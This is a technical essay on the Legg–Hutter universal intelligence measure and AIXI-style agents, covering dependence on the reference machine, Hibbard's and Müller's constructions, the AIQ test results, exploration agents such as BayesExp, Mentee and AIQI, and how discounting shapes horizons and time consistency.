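The danger was known well before 2015. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that a suitable machine can let one chosen environment $\mu$ settle everybody's score. The program "1" computes $\mu$. Programs that begin with between 1 and $n$ zeros and then a 1 never halt, which wastes the weight they would have carried. A program that begins with $n+1$ zeros runs the rest of its bits on an ordinary machine. The environment $\mu$ then has a weight of one half, and all the others together have less than $2^{-n}$, so

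$$\tfrac{1}{2}V^{\pi}_{\mu} \;\leq\; \Upsilon(\pi) \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2}V^{\pi}_{\mu} + 2^{-n}.$$

With $n = 10$, an agent's performance in all environments other than $\mu$ adds less than a thousandth to its score. If two agents' values in $\mu$ differ by more than about 0.002, the agent with the higher value in $\mu$ ranks higher.

Hibbard also saw that this could be used against AIXI. Given a finite table of what AIXI might do in its first $n$ steps, one can write an environment that gives AIXI no reward in those steps and gives some rival the full reward. If rewards in those steps carry most of the weight, the rival can outscore AIXI on a reference machine that favours this environment.

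Part of his criticism applies to every reference machine. Because the weights have a finite sum, a finite number of environments determines almost all of the score. A few lucky early actions in simple environments can therefore add more to the score than good play in very hard ones.

Hibbard doubted that Occam's razor belongs in the formula in this form. Solomonoff induction treats programs as answers and prefers shorter ones, but an intelligence test uses programs as questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. Hibbard kept this point in the version he published in 2009, remarking that the reviewers had discouraged it. The only easy reply I find within the theory is one he gives himself, that with infinitely many environments and a finite total, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

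Hibbard examined what happens when all environments have equal weight, which is possible only in a finite class. His environments are finite-state machines, which are tables that give the next state, the observation and the reward for each combination of state and action. He gives the same weight to all tables with the same number of states, and excludes any environment that can return to a state it has left. Every agent then has the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, a learning algorithm and an agent that picks its actions by flipping a coin both score one half.

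To see why, pick one entry in the table. Each environment with reward 0 in that entry has exactly one counterpart that has reward 1 there and is otherwise identical. An agent can't tell the two apart until it has acted and reached the entry. Across the whole class, each reward is therefore equally likely at every step, whatever the agent does. This result is related to David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorem that all optimisation algorithms do equally well on average over all finite problems.

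The ban on repeated states is essential because an agent could otherwise return to whatever had earned reward before. Hibbard defends the ban by citing the second law of thermodynamics, which prevents the physical universe from repeating a state exactly. He concludes that a useful measure must favour environments whose past helps an agent predict their future. Equal weights produce no ranking, so any ranking must come from an unequal prior that somebody chose.

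### Two unequal agents that both score 0

Exact Legg–Hutter scores are rare because each score is a sum of infinitely many terms, weighted by complexities that no program can compute. Alexander and Pedersen, in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, found a case in which almost all the terms cancel.

They let rewards run from −1 to 1, so that every environment has a mirror image with the opposite rewards. An agent that pays no attention to rewards acts the same way in both and earns opposite totals. If the two environments are equally complex, their contributions cancel. Alexander and Pedersen constructed a machine on which this happens for every pair but one. The remaining environment $\mu$ has a one-bit program and its mirror image has a two-bit program, so the score of such an agent is

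$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \tfrac{1}{4}V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The environment $\mu$ is a "Garden of Eden", in which the agent receives a reward of 1 at the start and loses it for good the first time it takes a forbidden action. Suppose one agent takes the forbidden action with a probability of 1% at each step, and another with a probability of 99%. After 100 steps, the first still has its reward with a probability of about 37%, and the second with a probability of 1 in $10^{200}$. But the score covers an infinite future, in which each agent eventually takes the forbidden action with probability 1, so both score exactly 0. An agent that never takes it scores one quarter.

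Alexander and Pedersen expect the objection that their machine is contrived. They conjecture that measures based on familiar machines contain similar paradoxes, though the infinite sum makes them hard to exhibit. They also concede that discounting would break the tie. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the careful agent's value in the garden would be about 0.50 and the reckless agent's about 0.01. They prefer to keep rewards undiscounted and let scores be hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that the careful agent scores higher. The tie requires both an odd machine and a particular way of counting later rewards.

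### A test on a simple machine

All these machines were designed to cause problems for the measure. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the measure into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), to see how it behaves on a machine that wasn't designed to do so.

Legg and Veness's reference machine runs BF, a tiny programming language by Urban Müller. Its eight symbols move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number in a cell, read, write and form loops. Legg and Veness added a symbol that writes a random value, so that environments could involve chance. To sample an environment, they generated random symbols until they reached the end-of-program symbol. Short programs turn up more often this way, so a plain average over the sample already gives them more weight, without any need to calculate Kolmogorov complexity.

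Each program reads the agent's recent actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. Since no general method can determine whether a program will halt, Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 computation steps in a cycle. They ran each remaining program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed, which fixes the expected score of a randomly acting agent at 0. They weighted rewards equally over episodes of fixed length.

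For most agents, each test used 10,000 samples and a tape with five different symbols. The published graph shows the agents in the expected order after 100,000 steps, with the approximation of AIXI at the top. In shorter episodes this agent fell behind because it learns slowly, while the others kept their order.

In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) repeated the test with new samples and found the same order at the default settings. The table lists the agents from lowest score to highest.

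| Agent | How it chooses actions | Vadinský's score minus the original, after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | at random | not given |
| Freq | usually the action with the best average reward so far | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | learns a value for each action in each situation | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | like Q(0), but also credits earlier actions for a reward | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
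| MC-AIXI | learns a model and plans with random simulations | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

MC-AIXI's score depends heavily on its configuration. Vadinský tried 840 configurations, which averaged 47.5 after 100,000 steps. The worst group averaged 26.8 and the best 51.9. Configurations that planned one step ahead averaged 39.8, compared with 49.5 for those that planned two to five steps ahead.

The two studies found different effects from small changes to the machine. Legg and Veness also ran tapes with 2, 10 and 20 symbols and reported qualitatively the same results, apart from slower learning. When Vadinský made the same changes, the order of the agents changed. With more symbols, and so more possible actions, every agent except Freq lost points, and MC-AIXI lost the most. He suspected that he had tuned the agents too closely to five symbols, which would partly explain the results. He still judged the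 test reliable overall in the published replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), but listed its dependence on the reference machine and its settings among its limits.

Legg and Veness took some hope from the fact that BF was "the first and only reference machine that we tried", since a sensible result at the first attempt suggests that sensible machines aren't rare, but they also called it a single data point. Later work has added agents rather than machines. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) tested two deep-learning methods, again on BF with five symbols. Given enough training, these methods reached about the same maximum as Q-learning.

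### Does training first help?

Legg and Veness accepted that the choice of reference machine matters for limited agents. They wrote that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score high on any machine, provided that agents are allowed to train on samples before the test. Genewein and colleagues set a similar condition. They say that AIXI, "when conditioned on all the training data", eventually outperforms more specialised algorithms as the set of tasks broadens.

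The claim is false without the condition, because the heaven-and-hell scale puts an untrained AIXI at 0.001 or below. The condition makes that counterexample much weaker, because practice lets the agent recover from a mistake that would otherwise be irreversible. After several practice rounds in which its preferred first action led to hell, an ordinary AIXI would presumably try another, find heaven and remember it for the test.

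Training helps AIXI less when its own prior is bad. For any fixed number $N$ of training steps, some reference machine gives AIXI a prior that the training does not correct. One can change the punishing environment behind the dogmatic prior so that it copies the ordinary mixture for $N$ steps, whatever the agent does, and punishes departures from $\pi$ only after that. Training gives the agent no evidence against this environment, so the original proof still holds, and the agent follows $\pi$ in the test.

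This construction no longer works if one fixes the agent's machine first and then allows as much training as the agent needs. But Legg and Veness do not prove that AIXI then scores high. Orseau's result is a reason to doubt that it does, because an agent can also stop exploring during training once it has found something good enough.

For simple machines, the invariance theorem does provide one guarantee. If an interpreter for machine $U$ takes $c$ bits on machine $U'$, each environment keeps at least $2^{-c}$ of its weight, so with non-negative rewards

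$$\Upsilon_{U'}(\pi) \geq 2^{-c}\,\Upsilon_U(\pi).$$

With a 4-bit interpreter, an agent that scores 0.8 on $U$ scores at least 0.05 on $U'$. With a 1,000-bit interpreter, the guaranteed minimum is too close to zero to be useful. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a test based on symbol sequences that uses a large language model as the reference machine. An interpreter that runs the language model's programs on an ordinary machine would have to reproduce the model, including billions of bits of weights.

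## Can the dependence on the reference machine be removed?

One way to try to remove the dependence is to find a universal machine so natural that everybody would accept it. The other is to keep the machine and change the agent, so that experience eventually outweighs any bias the machine introduced. Hutter's survey *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes formally identifying natural machines as the most important open problem, and probably the hardest. More modestly, he suggested listing properties that a good machine should have and showing that at least one machine has them all.

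### Machines that imitate each other

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) is the most ambitious attempt to remove the dependence. It begins with a string $s$ of a million random bits. An ordinary machine has no short program for $s$, so a random program prints it with a probability of about $2^{-1,000,000}$. Müller then defines a bad machine that prints $s$ when given the single bit 0, much like the machine that gives the Two Coins Game a weight of one half. On this machine the probability of $s$ is above one half. The theory treats all universal machines alike, so it gives no reason to prefer the first probability, though almost anybody would.

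Müller noticed that the bad machine needs only one extra bit, a leading 1, to imitate the ordinary one, whereas the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one, because its program has to contain $s$. Perhaps unnatural machines are in general those that are hard for other machines to imitate.

He turned this idea into a random walk. Once a universal machine has read the first bit of its program, it behaves like some other machine, and at least one of the two possible bits leaves a machine that is still universal. So one can start at any universal machine and move from machine to machine, tossing a coin for each bit unless only one bit leads to a universal machine. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, wherever it started, those shares would form a stationary distribution. They would give every machine a weight without anyone having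 to choose a reference machine. If the two machines above were the only ones, with jumps of probability 1/2 in one direction and $2^{-1,000,000}$ in the other, the walk would spend almost all its time at the ordinary machine.

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists on the set of all universal machines. His proof uses an infinite chain of machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$ The machine $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into a fixed ordinary machine, which makes $M_i$ universal. Otherwise it turns into $M_{i+1}$. The probability of moving on is 1/2 at the first link, 3/4 at the second and 7/8 at the third, and the product of these probabilities over the whole chain is about 0.289. A walk that starts at $M_1$ therefore has more than a one in four chance of following the chain forever. Since the walk can leave any machine for good, its long-run share of time at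 each machine is zero, so these shares cannot be used as weights.

A second proof shows that the problem is not limited to one awkward chain. A computable rule can relabel the outputs of all machines, so that every machine prints 01000 where it used to print 10111. The machines still imitate each other as before, so a stationary distribution would have to give the two strings the same probability. Other relabellings would require infinitely many strings to have this same probability, and the probabilities can add up to at most 1 only if each of them is zero.

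Some smaller collections of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine becomes the same fixed machine whenever a certain reset word appears in its program. But somebody has to choose the reset word and the fixed machine, and relabelling the outputs turns any such collection into another that works equally well.

Müller concluded that the dependence cannot be removed, because relabelling reflects a real freedom in how we describe things. A description of a gas can list positions or velocities first, and nothing about the gas determines the order. His conclusion goes somewhat further than his theorems, which concern methods that treat all labellings alike. A method could instead treat some labellings as simpler than others, but it would then need a measure of simplicity for labellings. Equal treatment also has little appeal in a theory of agents, since all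 agents score the same under Hibbard's equal weights.

### Small machines, close machines and the universe

An obvious alternative is to use the smallest universal machine. In 1956 Claude Shannon suggested measuring a Turing machine's size by multiplying its number of internal states by its number of symbols. Choosing the smallest would rule out machines with a punishing environment or a million-bit string built in, because they need large transition tables. But which machine is smallest depends on how the tape may start and on the model of computation. In 2007 Alex Smith proved that a machine with two states and three symbols is universal, provided that its tape starts with a suitable infinite pattern. If the tape must start blank apart from the program, the smallest known universal machines are several times larger. Other models, such as the lambda calculus, have their own smallest members.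 There is also no theorem that a small machine gives sensible weights to environments. With a small table, the program has to specify more, and which programs are short may be an accident of the table.

If we require short compilers to and from a machine we already trust, we still have to choose that machine, as Leike and Hutter objected. Requiring instead a group of machines that all have short compilers for one another does not help either, because every universal machine, including Müller's bad one, forms such a group with slight variants of itself.

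Eray Özkural proposed in 2015 treating the universe itself as the reference machine and measuring the complexity of a message by the amount of some physical resource needed to produce it. Nobody chose the universe, so this avoids the arbitrariness of picking a programming language, but someone still has to choose the resource. Özkural offers versions based on volume, energy and action (a quantity in physics that combines energy and time), and nothing guarantees that they rank messages in the same order. An agent would also have to know a good deal of physics before it could work out its prior, but the prior was meant to describe an agent that so far knows only that its environment is computable.

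### Is neutrality worth having?

Solomonoff came to think that his search for an objective reference machine was a mistake. In 2009 he recalled that he had long regarded the dependence on the machine as a serious flaw, but when he thought he had found an objective machine, he realised that he had no use for it. People who make predictions nearly always know something about the subject already, and they can put that knowledge into the machine they choose. A meteorologist might add the equations of air flow to the machine as built-in instructions. Hypotheses that use these equations then have short programs and high weights.

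*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a bound that shows how much this can reduce prediction loss. Suppose a predictor's loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits each time it gives probability $p$ to what actually happens. On any sequence, a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most $-\log_2 w$ bits, where $w$ is that predictor's prior weight. If the best weather model takes 1,000 bits to encode on a bare machine and 20 on the meteorologist's, the mixture's maximum extra loss relative to that model falls from 1,000 bits to 20.

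According to Sterkenburg, the established position among Bayesians is that a prior expresses assumptions nobody can justify absolutely, and that assumptions which help in some circumstances do harm in others. Genewein and colleagues mention a related criticism of AIXI, that average performance over all computable worlds isn't what matters when building systems for our own world. Restricting the class of environments would be a strong remedy, and they describe using a different reference machine as a softer version of it.

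I see little to object to in this defence for prediction, but it is weaker for agents. The dogmatic prior also puts "knowledge" into the machine, and it would serve an agent well if departing from the prescribed policy really did lead to hell. The machine's prior knowledge is therefore only as good as that of the person who chooses it. An intelligence scale based on such a machine would measure how well agents do in the environments that this person considers likely, which is useful but much less than Legg and Hutter wanted.

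### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that the choice of reference machine in Solomonoff induction is arbitrary. Defenders usually point out in reply that predictors based on different machines converge as data come in. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that anyone who wants to use the method cannot rely on this reply.

Neth starts from a version of Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". After ten zeros, most of us expect another zero. On an ordinary machine, "all zeros" has a shorter program than "ten zeros, then ones", but on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine the reverse is true, and the predictor expects a one. The convergence reply is that the predictors may disagree at first, but the disagreement will fade. Each machine's prior gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other's does, so the two priors agree on which events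 have probability zero. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that their forecasts almost surely merge, but it doesn't specify how soon.

A separate complaint is that no computer can calculate a universal prior. The usual reply is that computers can approximate one, for instance by spending a limited time searching for short programs. Neth uses an argument that Hilary Putnam devised in 1963 to prove that this reply conflicts with the reply to the complaint about the reference machine.

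Every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, which no universal prior does. A program can generate such a sequence by computing the prior's prediction at each step and outputting the bit with the lower probability. The prior then never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half. After 20 steps it has given the sequence so far a probability of less than one in a million, and it gives the infinite sequence a probability of zero.

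Two approximations may assign probability zero to different patterns, in which case the convergence theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart that at least one of the two must then assign positive probability to shared evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement. A method that people can use therefore cannot guarantee convergence. The approximations may come from two machines or from two ways of approximating the same machine, so agreeing on a natural machine would not remove the problem.

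Neth objects to requiring all acceptable approximations to agree on which events are impossible. They would then jointly rule out some computable patterns in advance, and the prior was attractive because it ruled out none. A better defence is that we hold the uncomputable prior itself and use the approximations only to work it out, as we use 3.1416 for $\pi$. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem if an agent could hold an uncomputable prior, but he doubts that a physical agent can. The comparison with $\pi$ is also slightly too favourable, because we can say how far 3.1416 is from $\pi$, whereas the known methods for approximating Solomonoff's predictor converge only in the limit and need not get closer at each step.

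The theorem guarantees a positive probability of lasting disagreement, but I am most persuaded by the more limited reply that this probability may be tiny. Putnam's sequence defeats a predictor by running a copy of it and doing the opposite of what it predicts. An adversary with access to the predictor's code could do that, but the weather presumably doesn't work that way. Neth has shown that convergence isn't guaranteed, but not how often real approximations would fail to converge.

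### Exploring in spite of the prior

The second route is to make the agent explore more than it would if it only maximized its expected reward. Leike and Hutter argue that an agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, when it knows little and depends on its prior, and that it then explores too little to discover where the prior was wrong.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013 and Leike later revised, does this. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes the revised version. Most of the time, the agent maximises expected reward, as AIXI does. But it also calculates its expected information gain, which measures how much its probabilities for the possible environments would change if it explored for a while. Whenever this gain exceeds a threshold, the agent ignores reward and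 explores for about the length of its effective horizon. The threshold slowly falls towards zero. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so the periods of exploration become rarer.

The dogmatic prior shows why this helps. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, AIXI never tests its belief that it is in the punishing environment, so that belief stays at 10/11. A test that settled the question would give BayesExp about 0.44 bits of information. Once the threshold falls below that, the agent departs from the policy and learns whether it is in the punishing environment.

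BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, so its average shortfall from the best attainable value shrinks to zero. This holds whichever machine supplied the prior, as long as the prior has finite entropy. Other agents have similar guarantees. One draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. Another, Inq, is strongly asymptotically optimal if it discounts geometrically. Lattimore and Hutter's proof that strong optimality is impossible doesn't apply to Inq, because the proof covers deterministic policies and Inq sometimes acts at random. Simpler exploration rules don't suffice in general environments. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that takes a random action at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ may never learn about something it can observe only at exponentially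 rarer moments.

### What exploration costs

The agent in that example believed with probability 10/11 that departing from its policy would send it to hell forever, and it departed from it anyway. This turned out well because the belief was false, but the agent would have done the same if the belief had been true. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Since an agent in hell counts as optimal, an agent can also reach weak asymptotic optimality by falling into a trap.

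Cohen and colleagues proved that this is close to unavoidable. They start with a lemma that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every sequence of actions. Suppose it tried some sequence only seven times, despite endless opportunities. There is a computable environment that matches the real one until the eighth attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent can't distinguish the two environments, so in the second it would never make the eighth attempt. It would miss the maximum reward at every later opportunity and so fall short of optimality. The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever, which they call the "No Heaven" assumption. They add that the existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without it.

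If one of the things to try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000, and its chance of surviving endless attempts is zero. By the theorem, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that after some time the agent has no recognisable opportunities to bring it about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that can't harm itself can't do much else either. They give the example of psychiatric hospitals, which have to worry even about pens. A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly optimal agents such as BayesExp.

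AIXI stops exploring when another attempt seems unlikely to be worthwhile, even though it may be missing something. In one of the paper's examples, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 at every step after that. The agent assigns equal probability to this time coming and to it never coming, and discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step. At the start, trying action 1 once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always choosing action 0. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the time will never come rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent gives up, with a chance of about 1% that action 1 would eventually have given twice the reward. That chance depends on the prior, and therefore on the reference machine, so the dependence returns once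 the agent is allowed to be prudent.

### Exploring under supervision

One proposal in online discussion of Leike and Hutter's result was to start with a learning phase. Before the agent acts freely, an operator overrides its controls and makes it do many different things, so that it can see that departing from some policy doesn't lead to hell. The operator, who presumably knows more about the world than the agent does, can leave out anything that is really dangerous.

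Critics in the same discussion asked how the operator would know when to end the learning phase. An agent might give great weight to an environment that is just like ours except that wonderful things happen once somebody blows up the sun, and no acceptable learning phase could test this. The punishing environment that behaves normally until training ends raises the same difficulty. The proposal's defender conceded that an absurd prior would need an absurdly long learning phase, so some priors would still be better than others. A learning phase can therefore correct for a moderately bad reference machine, but somebody still has to rule out worse ones.

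Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, spreads the supervision over its lifetime. It normally maximises expected reward, but it never explores on its own. The more it expects to learn from watching a mentor act for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. The guarantee requires a limited effective horizon and a prior that doesn't rule out the mentor's actual policy. The mentor doesn't need to be especially good at the task. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

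Mentee seems to me the most attractive of the proposed agents. If a dogmatic Mentee sees its mentor break the supposed rule and prosper, it learns that the rule was false. If the mentor never breaks the rule, the agent may stay dogmatic, but it will still match the mentor. The guarantee depends on the mentor rather than the reference machine. The mentor sets the standard that the agent is sure to reach and determines how safe the exploration is.

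### Learning without a model of the world

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent that predicts only its own return, which is the discounted total of its future rewards. AIXI and the later agents with comparable guarantees all model their environment. For each available action, AIQI predicts the return based on what usually followed that action in similar situations. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it takes a random one.

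Kim and Lee prove that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, AIQI can be set up so that, in every environment of the class it is built for, it eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best value attainable from its current situation, with probability 1. A tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99 would require at most one random step in 10,000. They also show that AIQI eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value as judged by any mixture over the class. In a sense this answers the complaint that optimality is relative to a prior, since the result holds for every prior over the class. But the best value is measured from AIQI's current situation, so AIQI can meet the guarantee while stuck in a trap. Because AIQI never stops taking random steps, it will eventually carry out every short sequence of actions, including any that destroys it, if such a sequence stays available.

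AIQI needs a prior over ways of predicting returns, though not over environments. This prior must give the correct predictor some positive weight, a requirement known as a grain of truth. The requirement is hard to meet because AIQI's returns depend on its later actions, which depend on its predictions and therefore on the prior. Kim and Lee meet it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves call the oracle. The theorem holds for any positive weights, so a bad choice can't prevent eventual success. But it doesn't limit how long success takes, and a very small weight on the correct predictor could delay it greatly.

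AIQI also works poorly with a learning phase in which an operator chooses the actions. It learns what return follows an action when the operator keeps choosing, which may differ from the return AIQI could achieve itself. Kim and Lee prove that such an agent can fail to find the best policy from somebody else's actions, even when AIXI would find it.

Genewein and colleagues accept in their Google DeepMind report that the choice of machine may matter in practice. As another remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a large model on it to approximate a universal predictor or agent. Enough data would outweigh the machine's influence on most predictions, though somebody has to decide which sources are interesting. Data about other people's actions will do less to reduce the machine's influence on an agent's beliefs about its own actions. For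 example, a million stories of people who broke a rule and came to no harm would be evidence against a hell for everybody who breaks it, but not against a hell reserved for the agent.

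## What do the discount function and the horizon decide?

Legg and Hutter's quick agent receives a reward of 0.9 in every cycle, while their explorer receives 0.2 for 80 cycles and 1.0 in each cycle after that. The quick agent has the higher total until cycle 640, when the totals are equal, and the explorer leads from then on. Neither agent changes at cycle 640, so a formula that gives each a single score must specify how much later cycles count.

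Under geometric discounting with a factor of $\gamma$ per cycle, the quick agent's value is 0.9 for every $\gamma$, and the explorer's is $0.2 + 0.8\,\gamma^{80}$. The explorer scores lower than the quick agent at $\gamma = 0.99$ (0.56) but higher at $\gamma = 0.999$ (0.94). Their values are equal when $\gamma$ is about 0.9983.

The same number determines what an agent does. If an agent knows that it can get a reward of 0.9 immediately, or a permanent reward of 1.0 after 80 poor cycles, it will explore only if its discount function gives enough weight to the rewards after those cycles.

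### How far ahead an agent looks

To make the effective horizon exact, let $\Gamma_t$ be the sum of all weights from step $t$ onwards. Leike defines the horizon at step $t$ as the shortest stretch that contains all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of this sum:

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \leq \varepsilon\}.$$

The horizon varies a good deal with the threshold $\varepsilon$ used to define it. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) sets $\varepsilon$ at one half, which gives an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ a horizon of 14 steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it would be 90. Legg and Hutter's rule of thumb, $1/(1-\gamma)$, gives 20.

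The table compares four kinds of discounting, using Hutter's threshold. The weight applies to a reward at a later step $t$, where $k$ is the current step. The last column shows when an agent that knows both options would accept the 80 poor cycles.

| Discounting | Weight | Effective horizon at step $k$ | When exploring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1 | $\ln 2 / \ln(1/\gamma)$ | at every age if $\gamma$ is above 0.9983, otherwise never |
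| Finite lifetime | 1 up to step $m$, then 0 | $(m-k+1)/2$ | while more than 640 cycles remain |
| Power | $t^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1 | about $(2^{1/(\beta-1)}-1)\,k$ | for $\beta = 2$, from an age of about 560 |
| Hyperbolic | $(1+\kappa(t-k))^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1 | about $(2^{1/(\beta-1)}-1)/\kappa$ | for $\beta = 2$, at every age if $\kappa$ is below about 0.0018 |

An agent with a finite lifetime explores when it is young and stops exploring as the end approaches. A power discounter does the opposite. With $\beta = 2$, its horizon is about equal to its age, which Hutter finds appealing because people of age $k$ usually don't plan much more than $k$ years ahead. A geometric discounter's horizon stays the same throughout its life.

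Geometric discounting suits an agent that survives each step with probability $\gamma$ and doesn't care what happens after its death. A finite lifetime is right if one knows when the agent will be switched off, though Hutter points out that people often decide how long to run a system based on how well it does. Economists use hyperbolic discounting to describe human choices. They usually set $\beta = 1$, which makes the sum of the weights infinite, and the horizon formula no longer applies.

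### Keeping to a plan

Many people would rather have \$110 in 31 days than \$100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, when the choice is between \$100 today and \$110 tomorrow, they take the \$100. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this finding to introduce agents that abandon their plans.

Hyperbolic discounting produces the reversal. Let $\beta = 1$ and $\kappa = 1$ per day. At the start, the \$100 is worth $100/31 \approx 3.23$ and the \$110 is worth $110/32 \approx 3.44$, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the \$100 is worth 100 and the \$110 is worth only $110/2 = 55$, so the agent takes the smaller sum, even though it has learned nothing new. On the same day, a geometric discounter with $\gamma = 0.95$ per day values the later sum at $110 \times 0.95 = 104.5$ and the earlier one at 100. The ratio was the same on day 0, so it plans to wait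 and does. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it would plan from the start to take the \$100.

To state the general rule, Lattimore and Hutter let the agent use a different list of weights at each step. Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that the agent gives at step $k$ to a reward at step $t$. The agent is time consistent, meaning that it never departs from its earlier plans in any environment, exactly when for every $k$ there is a constant $\alpha_k$ with

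$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \geq k.$$

The weights may all grow or shrink together as time passes, but the ratio between the weights of any two future steps must stay the same. This is enough to prevent preference reversals, because multiplying every value by the same positive constant doesn't change which policy has the highest value. The condition is also necessary. If an agent must choose between a reward at step $t_1$ and another at step $t_2$, the amounts can be set so that it is indifferent at the start. If the ratio of the two weights has changed by step $k$, the agent is no longer indifferent, and a slight change in the amounts can make it prefer one reward at the start and the other at step $k$.

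Hyperbolic weights fail this test because they depend on the delay $t-k$, so the whole curve slides forward as time passes. Geometric weights pass even if they slide. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that they are the only sliding weights that do, and Lattimore and Hutter derive his result from theirs in a few lines. If each date instead keeps the weight it was given at the start, any list of weights gives a consistent agent. Power discounting and a finite lifetime both work this way. The power discounter that starts exploring at age 560 is following the plan it had from the first step.

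The worst case in the paper is an agent that always considers only the present step and the next one. At each step it can move right and get nothing, or move up and collect a one-time reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. Moving up at the next step always looks better than moving up now, so the agent keeps moving right, intending to move up next time, and never collects anything. A geometric discounter with $\gamma = 0.95$ moves up at the fourth step and gets 4/5.

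Game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, which gives them this kind of horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think that serious trouble is rare there, presumably because few games reward delay in this way. They also prove that small inconsistencies do little harm. The loss, judged from the first step, is bounded by the accumulated differences between the weights the agent uses at different steps, so rounding errors in a geometric discount can't produce endless delay. An agent that knows its weights will shift may do best to give up some reward now to restrict its later choices, and they use game theory to work out what such an agent should do.

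### Procrastination in a chain of states

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tests three kinds of discounting in simulation. The simulation extends the AIXIjs program from Aslanides's thesis and uses an agent that already knows its environment, so neither a prior nor learning could affect the result. The environment is a short chain of states with two actions. One action gives an immediate reward of 4 and returns the agent to the start of the chain. The other moves the agent one state along and gives no reward until the agent has taken it six times in a row, when it gives 1,000. Over 200 steps, always taking the first action produced a total reward of 792, and always taking the second produced 33,000.

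The agent chose its actions with a random tree search that looked ten steps ahead for the geometric and hyperbolic discounts and seven for the power discount. At each step, Lamont and colleagues compared the agent's action with the action it had planned one step earlier.

| Discounting | Settings tried | Behaviour | Departures from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 1.0 | small reward up to 0.4, erratic at 0.5, large reward from 0.6 | none |
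| Hyperbolic, $\beta = 1$ | $\kappa$ from 1.0 to 3.0 | small reward up to 1.8, large reward above | 200 at $\kappa = 1.8$, otherwise none |
| Power | $\beta = 1.01$ | small reward for about 100 steps, then a mixture, then large reward only | none |

At $\kappa = 1.8$, the hyperbolic agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then set off for the large one, but it never set off. The paper remarks, "In effect, the agent is eternally procrastinating". The power discounter collected a total reward of 15,412, less than half of what was available, because it ignored the large reward for the first half of its run. After that, it left the small reward for the large one more and more often, until it took only the large one.

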